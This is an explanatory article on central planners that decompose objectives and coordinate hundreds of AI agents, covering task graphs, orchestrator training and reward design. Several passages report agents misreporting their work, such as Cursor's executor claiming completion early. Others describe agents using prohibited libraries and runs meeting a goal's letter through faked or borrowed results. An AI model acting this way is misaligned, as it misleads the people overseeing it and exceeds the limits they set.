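# Central goal setting and coordination for large populations of AI agents

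## What a central planner does

A central planner is a single AI system that sets goals for many other AI systems. It starts with what a person or organisation wants, works out the tasks needed to achieve it, assigns each task to a separate system, tracks the results, and changes the assignments when they stop making sense. Software companies also call it an orchestrator, a manager or a main agent. By late 2026, these companies were selling planners that direct hundreds of agents, and AI laboratories had run far larger populations.

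### The terms, in one small example

For example, a company that makes cargo bicycles might ask a planner for a market report to help it decide whether to sell them in a new country. The company is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it should follow. The *overall objective* is what the principal wants the whole group to achieve, which here is a report sound enough to base the decision on. The planner has five *workers*, agents that carry out a goal but don't set goals for others. One estimates the size of the market, one collects competitors' prices, one summarises the law on cargo bicycles, one reads customer reviews, and one checks everyone's figures against their sources.

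Each worker has its own *goal*, meaning whatever somebody tells, trains or pays that agent to achieve. A goal with a defined end is a task. A worker can meet its goal without serving the overall objective. For example, if most customers in the new country lease their bicycles, the worker on prices can fill in a flawless table of purchase prices, as its goal requires, and still leave the company with a misleading report.

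An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions, such as running code or searching the web. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of systems in which several language models work together, describes an agent as a loop. At each step, the agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant information from memory, reasons about both, makes a plan, acts through a tool and stores the result. The planning step is u = P(g, r, c) (time subscripts omitted), where the plan u depends on the goal g, the reasoning r and the retrieved context c. A central planner mostly works on g. It can also influence c through the files and messages it passes along, but the worker agent handles the rest of the loop.

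*Allocation* means deciding which agent gets which goal, and how much compute, time and access comes with it. The agent working on prices might get a web browser and two hours, while the one working on the law might get a stronger model and a paid legal database.

The remaining part is the *topology*, which is who may send messages to whom. Qi and colleagues treat it as a graph, with agents as points and permitted channels as lines. If the five workers talk only to the planner, the graph is a hub with five lines. If all six agents may talk to each other, it has 15 lines. If the company wants prices from 40 competitors, the planner can put three new agents under the worker on prices, which then splits the list among them. That worker becomes a *sub-planner*, an agent that receives a goal from above and divides it among agents below it, and the graph changes from a hub to a tree.

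### Once round the cycle

The planner first divides the overall objective into goals that separate agents can pursue, a step called *decomposition*. It then allocates the goals, and the workers start, in parallel where they can, though the checker has to wait for results to check. As results come in, the planner inspects them or leaves that to a separate *monitor*, which is a person, program or model that checks agents' actions and messages for errors or forbidden behaviour. Suppose the worker on the law finds that a subsidy for business buyers ends next year. The estimate of market size now rests on a false assumption, although nobody has made a mistake. The planner revises that goal to ask for two estimates, one with the subsidy and one without, and the cycle repeats from there.

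Google (2026) describes how, in May, its programming tool Antigravity turned a single prompt into a basic operating system that could run the video game Doom. An agent called the Sentinel took in the request and started an Orchestrator, which wrote no code. The Orchestrator broke the requirements into milestones and sent out other agents: Explorers to study the requirements and propose a strategy, Workers to write and test the code, Reviewers to check the changes, and Critics to look for gaps with adversarial tests.

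A scheduled job monitored the agents' progress files. When a file had gone too long without a change, the Sentinel shut down the stuck agent and started a replacement. Before the Sentinel could tell the user that the work was finished, an Auditor had to search the code for faked results, such as hard-coded test answers. The planner, called the Orchestrator, was also replaced periodically, because a language model can hold only so much text at once. After starting a set number of agents, it wrote its state to files and handed over to a successor with the same goals and permissions.

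The run used 93 subordinate agents and 15,314 calls to the model, and would have cost $916.92 at Google's public prices. The resulting system was basic, lacking floating-point arithmetic and sandboxing, for example. An earlier run had produced a working system faster because Google's staff had forgotten to clear the conversations from past attempts, and the agents had drawn on them. That run met its goal as the prompt stated it, but its principal wanted a system built from scratch. It took a person who found the speed odd to notice the difference. The staff then added guardrails and started again.

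### Three degrees of centralisation

At one extreme, a central planner chooses every action of every agent. Drone light shows come close to this. *Flexible Centralization in Multi-agent Learning & Control*, an Interconnects essay on steering groups of robots, speculates that the drones follow fixed GPS paths and have no information about their neighbours. Control engineers have worked this way for decades because it extends methods they already know. But the controller must communicate with each machine, and the computation grows at least with the square of the number of machines. The number of possible combinations of actions grows even faster. If each of the five workers on the market report has ten possible next steps, the planner faces 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations at every step; with 20 workers it faces 10²⁰. Real controllers have ways to avoid listing them all, but a planner that dictated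 every search query for the market report would probably gain little from having workers.

A planner can instead choose the goals and leave the actions to the agents. The Interconnects essay argues for an arrangement like this, which it calls "flexible centralization". Agents decide based on what they observe around them, while a central system steers their behaviour in the desired direction. The essay compares the agents to bees, which learn from the hive where to go and make their own decisions once they are out.

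The planner can instead set only rules or prices. In the market report, the workers would pick their own topics. The planner would announce that each verified finding earns ten credits, each database query costs one, and no agent may contact a competitor under a false name. If no worker looked into the law, the planner would raise the reward for legal findings until one did.

The main subject here is the planner that chooses goals and lets the agents choose their actions. Google's Orchestrator works this way. The approach suits language models because an agent that can work out how to reach a result needs only a description of that result. Such systems still have rules. For example, Google's agent teams must keep to the permissions the user has set for the project.

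Qi and colleagues instead divide systems into centralised, distributed and hybrid. They say a single controller keeps overall planning consistent and message routing simple, but scales poorly and can bring down the whole system if it fails. Their hybrid type, with central decisions at the top and autonomy below, is the closest match to a planner that only sets goals. But their scheme doesn't separate who sets the goals from who talks to whom. The planner of the market report could set all five goals and still let the worker on prices ask the worker on the law about import duties. Products also mix central and distributed features. In Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, a later Antigravity feature, named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work.

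### Why a thousand agents are not just a bigger team

With five workers, the planner can read everything, and so can a person at the company, but this stops being possible at quite a small scale. Fewer than 100 agents made the 15,314 model calls behind Google's operating system, and a person who spent one minute on each call would need about 255 hours, or more than six working weeks, to read them. A language model planner reads much faster, but it also has a limit on how much it can read, which is why the Orchestrator needed successors. Past a certain size, both the planner and the people at the company work from summaries, often written by the agents whose work they describe.

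Agents in a large population may also make the same errors, because many of them may be copies of one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that software is easy to duplicate, so the cost of training one model can be spread over millions of instances. It lists the correlated failures of similar agents among the risks. Suppose the planner asks five agents to check one figure, and each misses a given kind of error one time in ten. If their misses are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they are identical copies with the same blind spot, the chance is closer to one in ten, and the four extra checks make the planner more confident while catching almost no additional errors.

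Errors can also spread through the planner. If one worker invents a market size, the figure can end up in the planner's summary and then in every worker's next instructions. Qi and colleagues observe that the longer such a chain grows, the harder it becomes to find the agent and the step that introduced the error.

A central planner also reduces the number of communication channels. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might communicate, which is 15 pairs for six agents, 4,950 for a hundred and 499,500 for a thousand. Routing all messages through the planner cuts the number of channels to n − 1, but the planner then has to handle every message. A tree of sub-planners spreads this load. If the planner and each sub-planner direct ten agents, three levels below the planner are enough to reach 1,000 workers. However, a worker's report then passes through two sub-planners on its way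 up, and each may leave out important information.

### From distributed AI to agent swarms

The idea of a central planner is older than language models. Around 1980, researchers in distributed artificial intelligence began to study how several programs, each with part of the information, could solve a problem together. In the contract net, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980, a manager program announced a task, other programs bid for it, and the manager awarded the contract.

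Robotics researchers took up the same question and met a physical obstacle. The Interconnects author, who worked on small robots, complained that researchers simulated thousands of cooperating machines while most real applications never got past ten. In a simulator built by the author's group, even flocking and forming shapes broke down when messages between robots arrived only intermittently. The systems that worked at scale tended to run in tightly controlled places. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues still described working multi-agent systems as rare, and gave automated warehouses as an example of a controlled setting.

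Agents built from language models run in data centres, so they don't have to communicate through moving radios, and they can take a goal in ordinary English. The first well-known systems were small. Qi and colleagues list two from 2023: CAMEL, a conversation between two copies of one model, and Generative Agents, a simulated community of 25 agents with no central controller. Other early frameworks, such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, imitated a software company. Their designers fixed the roles (product manager, architect, engineer) and the procedure in advance, so people did most of the planning.

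Newer planners decide which agents to create. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Agent Swarm in January 2026 and extended it in April to as many as 300 agents at once, with no predefined roles, according to Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes the version offered with the company's later K3 model, which also allows up to 300 agents and can run up to 4,000 parallel steps. Moonshot uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach the main agent to direct the others.

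Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that one Claude model spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 others, after a staff member asked for an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The run did not prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two agents developed the key ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 13 checked the arguments and two helped to write the paper. The other 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Using half the agents this way may still be reasonable when nobody knows in advance which attempt will succeed.

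*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one that a computer can check line by line. Anthropic's first such proof, in September, took dozens of agents. The largest group on record, described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), had about 10,000 agents running at once.

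These figures measure somewhat different things. Google's 93 is the number of agents used over a whole run, while OpenAI's 10,000 is a number working at the same time. Moonshot's 300 is the most a customer can get, and we can infer little from that about typical use.

Most of the reported uses are in mathematics and software. In August, Google (2026) listed seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that its agent teams had solved, a processor simulator they had written from scratch, and speed improvements that open-source projects had accepted. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*, from November, adds chemistry and machine-learning engineering, all in collaboration with human experts. Moonshot promotes its swarm for large-scale search, which is closer to the bicycle company's market report. In much of the mathematics and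 software work, a proof checker or a test suite can reject a bad result without anyone having to read it, but the market report has no such check.

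## Dividing an objective into tasks

A language model planner divides an objective by writing a plan. It reads the request and descriptions of the agents it can use, drafts a list of subtasks, and works out which ones need results from other subtasks. It then writes instructions for each subtask and a test for whether that subtask is finished. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, write the first draft of the plan as P₀ = planner(Q, A), where Q is the request and A is the set of agent descriptions. If the request leaves something out, the planner has to guess it from general knowledge.

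The plan is usually a directed acyclic graph. Each point is a task, and an arrow from one task to another means the second needs the first one's output. "Acyclic" means the arrows never form a loop, because two tasks that wait for each other can never start. In the prototype that He and colleagues built, each point holds a description of the task, the agent that will do it, the inputs it needs and the outputs it will produce. The inputs and outputs determine the arrows. For example, a task that calculates the distance between two birthplaces has to wait for the searches that find them.

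### A migration in six tasks

Suppose the cargo bicycle company wants to move its online shop from an old database to a new one. A planner might produce this plan, with its own estimates of the hours:

| Task | Hours | Waits for | Earliest finish | Test for completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. List every place where the shop's code uses the old database | 2 | nothing | hour 2 | A text search finds no use missing from the list |
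| B. Design the new database | 3 | A | hour 5 | Everything on the list has a place in the design |
| C. Write a script that copies the data | 4 | B | hour 9 | Record counts and order totals match on a test copy |
| D. Rewrite the shop's code | 6 | B | hour 11 | The shop's existing tests pass with the new database |
| E. Write tests that compare the old shop with the new one | 3 | A | hour 5 | The old shop passes when compared with itself |
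| F. Rehearse the move and switch over | 2 | C, D and E | hour 13 | The comparison tests pass on the real data |

One worker would need 20 hours, and two would need 13. After A, one of the two does B while the other does E, then one does D while the other does C, and either can do F. A third worker would have nothing useful to do.

The longest chain in the graph, called the critical path, is A, B, D, F, which takes 2 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 13 hours. Extra workers can't shorten it, because each task needs the output of the one before. For example, workers can't rewrite code for a database before it has been designed. If the total work is W hours, the longest chain is L hours and there are p workers, the job takes at least max(W/p, L). With two workers, this minimum is max(10, 13) = 13 hours, and it stays at 13 hours even with 1,000 workers.

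To finish sooner, the planner has to change the graph. It could split D into three parts of two hours each, which cuts the chain through D to nine hours. The job would still take 11 hours, because the chain A, B, C, F takes that long, and finishing in that time would require a third worker. The workers on D would also have to agree on how their parts fit together, which takes time that the estimate doesn't include. Alternatively, the planner could remove an arrow by letting D start from a rough draft of the design, though some of the code may then need rewriting.

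### Fixed plans and growing plans

To write this table, the planner must be able to name all six tasks before anyone starts. But the agent doing task A may discover that an accounting program also reads the old database. The migration would then need a seventh task, which the planner couldn't have found by reading the request more carefully.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin describes how the software company Cursor tried to get AI agents to build a web browser. A single agent with a detailed plan lost track of what it was doing and often stopped to declare success when it was far from finished. Lin then had the agent plan a dependency graph of tasks, and manually started other agents on them. They got through more work, but the results weren't much better, because the agents couldn't communicate or give feedback on the project as a whole.

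A later version of Cursor's system had a planner that laid out the whole approach, an executor that handed out the tasks, and a judge that decided whether to run another round. The system could only move as fast as its slowest worker, and agents that had taken a bad approach kept going until the next round. Cursor then dropped the separate planner and let the executor plan as it went. This made the system flexible, but the executor now had to plan, research, hand out tasks, review code, merge it and judge whether the job was done. It started doing the work itself, would not create more than a few tasks, and reported that the job was done before it was.

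In the final design, a root planner plans continuously and writes no code. It looks at the current code and issues tasks that would bring it closer to the goal. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code, and sends back a note on what it did and any concerns, deviations and findings. The planner reads the note and issues more tasks. It doesn't need to draw a dependency graph, because it can issue whichever tasks are ready to start. In the migration, that would be one task at the beginning and two more at hour 2.

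Planning is also recursive. When a planner judges that its scope can be subdivided, it creates a sub-planner that takes full responsibility for one slice and can divide it again. If the shop's code had 400 files, task D might go to a sub-planner, which would split it into orders, stock and customer accounts, and might assign the orders slice to a sub-planner of its own. The root planner would only need to know that these slices exist. Lin found that a single planner on a large project became overloaded and focused too narrowly.

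The system peaked at about 1,000 code changes an hour and made 10 million tool calls in a week, with no human intervention after the start. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the recursion, since Cursor also changed its models and instructions along the way. Recursion also doesn't remove the longest chain of dependent tasks. Ten sub-planners can issue tasks at the same time, but the shop's code still has to wait for the database design.

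In *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that systems which choose the next agent at each step adapt well but become unstable as tasks get more complex, with agents drifting out of their roles, while systems that fix the structure beforehand are stable but adapt poorly. Their method learns to estimate, for each task and budget, which agents are relevant and which of them should exchange results. A second component then picks agents step by step within those limits, and loses reward for every token (a short piece of text) it uses. On six benchmarks, the method beat other adaptive systems by 8.42% on average and used 43.19% fewer tokens. The benchmarks are short coding, knowledge and maths problems, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a project that lasts a week.

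### What a goal has to contain

The workers in Cursor's final design know nothing about the wider project, so their instructions have to contain everything they need. For task D, the planner might write:

> Rewrite the shop's order, stock and account code to use the new database, so that the company can switch off the old server. Deliver one branch of the code and a note on anything that departs from the design. Change only the files on the attached list. You have six hours and 300 model calls. You may read the old database but not write to it, and you may not add outside libraries. Stop when the existing tests pass or the budget runs out, and report in either case.

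This covers the purpose, the output, the boundaries, the budget, the permissions and the stopping condition. Each one prevents a different kind of trouble.

If the planner leaves out the purpose, which is to switch off the old server, the worker might keep the old database as a fallback. All the tests would pass, but the company would still be paying for the server. Lin describes a similar problem with the browser. The agents were told to implement the official web specifications but weren't told what the browser was for, and they put a lot of work into obscure, rarely used features.

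If the planner doesn't specify what task A should output, the worker on task A might report that the code uses the old database in about 40 places. This could be true, but the worker on task B needs a list of those places.

Boundaries stop workers from getting in each other's way. Cursor once required every code change to be completely correct before an agent could submit it. A single typo could then hold up everyone, and many workers left their own tasks to fix it at the same time. Allowing a small, steady rate of errors worked better, though Lin thinks such a system needs a final clean-up before release.

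A budget should contain numbers. When Lin's instructions asked for "many tasks", the planner created only a few, and asking for 20 to 100 made it far more ambitious. A worker with no upper limit could instead do too much, and use up the budget meant for the whole migration on one difficult bug.

Permissions also have to be explicit. Cursor told its agents to build the browser from scratch, but they used outside libraries until Cursor listed the prohibited ones for a later run. More capable models don't necessarily need fewer explicit limits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), which announced the model in July, warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets small problems or an ambiguous request. The company attributes this to training on long, difficult tasks and recommends writing stricter limits into the instructions.

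Without a stopping condition, an agent may stop too early, as Lin's first one did, or never stop. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) deliberately told groups of coding agents to make real, correct and useful progress on a research topic without stopping. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. It might have worked better to limit the number of unreviewed results, so that the agents paused whenever their readers fell behind.

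A planner's instructions can also be too detailed. Lin found that an agent given a list of specific things to do pays less attention to the wider aim and starts to treat anything missing from the list as unimportant. Lin also found that constraints such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish. These are one team's impressions from one project, not results from a controlled comparison, but they suggest that a planner should state the purpose and limits of a task and let the worker choose the method.

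### Training a planner to divide work

So far, the planner has relied on what a language model learned about projects in its earlier training. Researchers can also train it on the results of its own plans.

Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed feudal reinforcement learning in 1993 for a single learner with several levels, where each level sets subgoals for the one below. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019) made the levels into separate agents. Only the manager gets the reward for the real task. Its messages define the workers' rewards, so it has to learn which subgoals lead to a good result.

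In their simplest experiment, the manager can see which of several landmarks is the correct one but can't move. The worker can move but doesn't know which landmark is correct. If the worker is at position x, the manager has named landmark g and the correct landmark is g*, then the rewards are proportional to:

- worker: −|x − g|
- manager: −|x − g*|

A worker that follows a bad order to the wrong landmark still gets its full reward, and the manager loses reward instead. The worker can therefore learn to follow orders while the manager is still giving bad ones. If the two shared one reward, a worker that obeyed a bad order would get a low reward and might learn to ignore orders altogether.

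Ahilan and Dayan trained the workers first, because a manager might otherwise give up on useful subgoals that the workers hadn't yet learned to reach. They also made the manager keep each subgoal for several steps. They compared this feudal method with MADDPG, an established method that trains agents centrally, and gave the MADDPG agents a shared reward. With one worker and three landmarks, the two methods scored almost the same (−6.63 for the feudal method and −6.58 for MADDPG, where closer to zero is better). The feudal method scored better with 12 landmarks (−7.79 against −15.96) and with ten workers and six landmarks (−8.96 against −19.80).

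The advantage appeared only when the problem got bigger, which is encouraging for large populations. But the researchers decided who would be the manager and gave it a fixed set of subgoals to choose from. Most of the planner's work in the migration is coming up with the six tasks, and this manager never had to come up with its own subgoals.

Moonshot AI trains the planner in its Agent Swarm to invent the tasks. *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* traces the idea to an employee who, in June 2025, was writing a program to collect news about stocks. After 100 lines of if-else rules, she realised she was building a multi-agent system by hand, and wondered why the model couldn't design one itself.

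The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by Moonshot's Kimi Team, explains the training. It starts from the problem that an agent working one step at a time runs into bottlenecks on large jobs, citing Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system among other sources. Moonshot trains only the planner, or orchestrator, and the workers are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model. This makes it easier to assign credit, since whether the final answer is right doesn't show how well each worker did. The practice problems call for wide searches, several lines of reasoning or a lot of reading, but they don't include an instruction to work in parallel, so the orchestrator has to learn that this helps.

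The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures the quality of the final answer. Used alone, it tends to produce what the report calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator goes back to working as a single agent. To counter this, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating workers. But the orchestrator can earn that reward by creating many workers with pointless tasks, so r_finish rewards it for subtasks that workers complete. It could still assign trivial subtasks that are sure to succeed. Moonshot gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator is rewarded only for the quality of the final answer.

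Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, using a measure called critical steps. It treats a run as a series of stages. In each stage t, the orchestrator takes some steps of its own and may start a group of workers, and the stage lasts as long as its slowest worker:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Here S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i,t is the number taken by worker i. The stages of the migration could be A, then B and E, then C and D, then F. If one step takes an hour, the workers contribute 2 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 13 steps and the orchestrator adds one per stage, for a total of 17. Adding ten more workers to the third stage doesn't change the total unless they shorten task D.

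The measure can exceed the longest chain because, in a system that runs in stages, each stage has to wait for the slowest task in the one before it. Suppose E takes five hours instead of three. In the task graph, C and D can start as soon as B is finished, so with enough workers the migration still takes 13 hours. In a system that runs in stages, C and D also have to wait for E, which adds two hours. Cursor abandoned its fixed rounds because of the same problem.

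On WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting many facts from the web, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with the largest advantage at the highest scores. Moonshot AI's announcement post, *Kimi K2.5*, reports an 80% cut in total running time in internal tests. Neither figure means that the swarm did less work. Critical steps count only the slowest worker in each stage, and Moonshot AI tells customers that swarm tasks use significantly more credits.

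The swarm's answers also improved, from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch and from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information online. But a single agent that cleared old material whenever its memory filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp. Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore come from giving each worker a fresh memory and returning only its conclusions to the orchestrator. The comparisons also can't separate the effect of training the orchestrator from the effect of having more agents.

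The April version, K2.6, raised the limit on workers to 300. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, it also lets the orchestrator reassign a task or write new subtasks if a worker fails or gets stuck. With an experimental feature called Claw Groups, the orchestrator can also give tasks to people and to agents that run on other companies' models. The K2.6 swarm scored 86.3% on BrowseComp. A single K2.6 agent scored 83.2%, already higher than the K2.5 swarm, and in July a single K3 agent scored 91.2%, higher than the K2.6 swarm. For getting a better answer to one hard question, waiting for the next model has so far worked at least as well as adding workers. The stronger reason to use a swarm is its speed on wide searches.

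### Letting people edit the plan

Before hundreds of agents start work, the company may want a person to check the plan. According to He and colleagues, earlier tools such as Cocoa and Magentic-UI let users add, change or remove steps in a plan whose steps follow one after another. Their prototype shows the plan as a graph. Users can edit tasks and arrows directly, ask the model to merge or split tasks, or describe in words a change to the whole plan or a selected part.

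Thirteen people at an industrial research lab each used the prototype and a simpler version to repair eight plans, which could contain errors. Ten preferred to inspect and correct a plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to guide their corrections. Participants mostly told the planner exactly what to change. Only nine of their 178 messages described a problem and left the solution to the model. The additional editing tools reduced effort, but the plans were slightly worse than those made with the basic tools. People also checked less as the sessions went on, and by the end some tired participants were accepting results because they looked plausible. This suggests that any safeguard that relies on a person approving one plan after another may become less reliable over time.

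He and colleagues also tested how well a model carries out such corrections. They damaged 200 correct plans to produce 1,150 faulty ones, and gave the model a written instruction for repairing each. When they ran the repaired plans for the maths problems, the final answer was right 84.0% of the time if the model had rewritten the whole plan, but 55.3% if it had made a series of separate edits. The difference came from repairs that changed the plan's structure. When the plan needed an extra task, rewriting succeeded 86.0% of the time and editing 26.8%, because a mistake in an early edit spoiled the later ones. Both methods scored 86.0% when the plan only needed a different agent for one task.

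In the benchmark, a complete rewrite left at least 97% of the other tasks unchanged on average, although participants had thought of it as a gamble. The benchmark's instructions named the exact task to change, so vaguer requests may well change more of the other tasks.

These plans were for answering single questions. Nobody will read a graph of 1,000 tasks, and a planner like Cursor's never has a complete graph to show. A person could still approve the top level of the tree, perhaps ten slices with their budgets and permissions, and require the planner to ask before adding another slice. In the migration, this review would give the company a chance to notice that nobody had mentioned the accounting program. The review wouldn't catch a bad task that a sub-planner writes three days later.

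## Giving each agent a reward that serves the whole

If its agents learn from rewards, a planner can also choose what earns a reward instead of writing tasks, and let the agents find out what to do. The manager in Ahilan and Dayan's feudal experiments did this in part, but it still had to name a landmark for each worker. A planner that only designs rewards needs a reward rule that produces what the principal wants when every agent pursues its own reward.

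In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) wrote that the central problem in designing large groups of learning agents is choosing a private reward gᵢ for each agent i that serves the overall result, G. They had in mind systems such as constellations of satellites, where no central processor can work out what every part should do or send out those instructions.

A good private reward has to be aligned with G. If agent i switches from one action to another while everyone else stays put, gᵢ should rise when G rises and fall when G falls. *COSAC* (2026), a paper on teams whose agents act in turn, writes the condition as

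sign[gᵢ(a) − gᵢ(a′)] = sign[G(a) − G(a′)]

for any two actions a and a′ of agent i. The reward should also be learnable, meaning that it depends mostly on the agent's own action. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* treats learnability as a signal-to-noise ratio, and notes that a group generally can't have perfect alignment and perfect learnability for all its agents at once.

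The planner could let each agent keep whatever it gets for itself, which is a selfish reward. It could give everyone G, which is a shared reward. Or it could give each agent a *difference reward*:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all, with agent i's action replaced by a default)

### Ten agents and one server

Suppose ten agents each need somewhere to run their code. A shared server is worth 10 − k to each of its k users, because it slows down as more of them join. Each agent also has a private machine worth 2.5. The overall result is the sum of what all ten get:

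G(k) = k(10 − k) + 2.5(10 − k)

With selfish rewards, a seventh agent joins the server because it gets 3 there instead of 2.5. An eighth would get only 2, so it stays away. The agents settle at k = 7 users with a total reward of 28.5, although k = 4 would give 39.

The selfish reward leaves out what joining costs the others. A fifth user gains 2.5 by moving to the server, but the four agents already there lose 1 each, so G falls by 1.5. If the default action is to use the private machine, the difference reward for a server user is

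Dᵢ = G(k) − G(k − 1) = 8.5 − 2k

and an agent on its private machine gets 0. The reward for being on the server is 0.5 with four users and −1.5 with five, so the fifth agent stays out.

| Reward | What a server user gets | Change for a fifth user who joins | Where the agents settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 10 − k | +2.5 | k = 7, total 28.5 |
| Shared | G(k) | −1.5 | k = 4, total 39, if they can learn it |
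| Difference | 8.5 − 2k | −1.5 | k = 4, total 39 |

The choice of default doesn't affect what the agents prefer. If the default were to switch the agent off, the agent would get 11 − 2k on the server and 2.5 on its own machine, and the gap would still be 8.5 − 2k. Wolpert and Tumer named this version the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him.

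Adding capacity can leave selfish agents worse off. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, describe six drivers split equally over two routes, each with a travel cost of 83. A shortcut then opens between the routes. The first driver to take it has a cost of only 81, so others follow, until all six have a cost of 92. The first switch saves that driver 2 but raises the total for all six from 498 to 524. Under a difference reward, that switch would lower the driver's reward by 26, so no one would take the shortcut.

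The same paper simulated data networks with an agent on every router. When each agent chose the path with the lowest routing cost for its own data alone, routing costs were up to 32% higher than when agents had rewards designed to serve the whole network. This was despite the agents in the first group having exact costs, while the others had to estimate them.

### Why a shared reward gets noisy

The shared reward looks as good as the difference reward in the table, but it is harder to learn from in a large population. Suppose there are 100 such groups, with 1,000 agents in all, and every agent receives the total for all 100 servers. While learning, each agent chooses at random, using its group's server 40% of the time. The total from the other 99 groups then varies with a standard deviation of about 34 per round, while a fifth user who leaves a server improves the total by only 1.5. Even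 after an agent has tried each choice for 1,000 rounds, the random error in comparing the two averages would be about 1.5, as large as the effect the agent is trying to detect.

With a difference reward, the contributions of the other 99 groups appear in both terms and cancel. The agent's reward still depends on what the other nine agents in its group do, but no longer on the size of the population.

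### Where the agents settle

Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that difference rewards turn the agents' problem into an exact *potential game*. In such a game, whenever one agent alone changes its action, a function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's reward. With difference rewards, the potential is G, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i's action and so cancels when we compare two of that agent's actions. Every such change that improves the agent's reward therefore raises G. G can't rise forever in a finite game, so these changes must eventually stop.

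The selfish server game is also a potential game, but its potential isn't G, so play stops at seven users. Even with G as the potential, the agents may stop at a poor result. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents choose between A and B. The team gets 8 if both choose A, 0 if both choose B and −12 if they differ. If both start at B, either agent would lower the team's reward to −12 by switching alone, so they stay at 0. A planner that could tell both to switch would get the team 8.

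The argument also depends on agents switching one at a time. If all ten start on their private machines, each sees that joining the server would raise G by 6.5. If they all join at once, k is 10 and the total is 0. The planner would have to let only a few agents reconsider in each round.

### COMA and QMIX

To compute a difference reward, the planner must know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. With a simulator it can rerun the situation, but each agent needs its own rerun. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the reruns with a learned estimate. Their method, COMA, trains a central network, called a critic, to predict the team's return Q from the state of the world and everyone's actions. It then gives agent i this learning signal:

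Aᵢ = Q(actual actions) − Σ πᵢ(u) · Q(same actions, but agent i does u)

The sum is over every action u available to agent i, and πᵢ(u) is the probability that the agent would choose it. This average replaces the default action, which can be hard to choose in practice. Suppose four other agents are on the server and our agent joins with probability 0.4. Joining gives a total of 37.5 and staying out gives 39, so the average is 38.4. The signal is −0.9 for joining and +0.6 for staying out.

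In StarCraft battles where each unit saw only its surroundings, COMA did better than the other actor-critic methods that Foerster and colleagues tested, and its best agents were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole state. The critic is needed only in training, and afterwards each unit acts on its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. It lets a planner do the computationally heavy central work once and then have the agents act without central control.

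*QMIX* (2018) uses the same arrangement but learns a separate value function for each agent. A mixing network combines these into a value for the team, and is constrained so that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore pick the action with its own highest value, and together these actions form the best joint action according to the network, without a search through all the combinations.

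The restriction prevents QMIX from representing G correctly in some ordinary problems, including the server. Joining raises G when up to three others are there and lowers it when there are more, but QMIX must rank joining and staying out in the same order whatever the others do. It might still learn to send four particular agents to the server. The two-agent game with A and B has the same problem. Garrido-Merchán shows that the simplest version of the method, which adds the agents' values, is wrong by at least 8 somewhere in that game, however much data it gets.

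### Credit in teams of language models

In a team of language models, an action can be a whole message or research report, and the reward often comes only once, at the end. In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI avoided dividing credit among the agents by training only the orchestrator. Researchers have since tried training all the agents.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) gave the shared reward to a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists, all running on one model. Every token any agent wrote got the same credit. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, so estimating each agent's contribution isn't strictly necessary at this size. But the average includes single-agent runs, and the researchers didn't train a comparable model on single-agent work alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the shared reward for teams. The method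 also needed large batches of practice runs to average out the noise, and the researchers doubt whether it would scale on its own to hundreds of agents.

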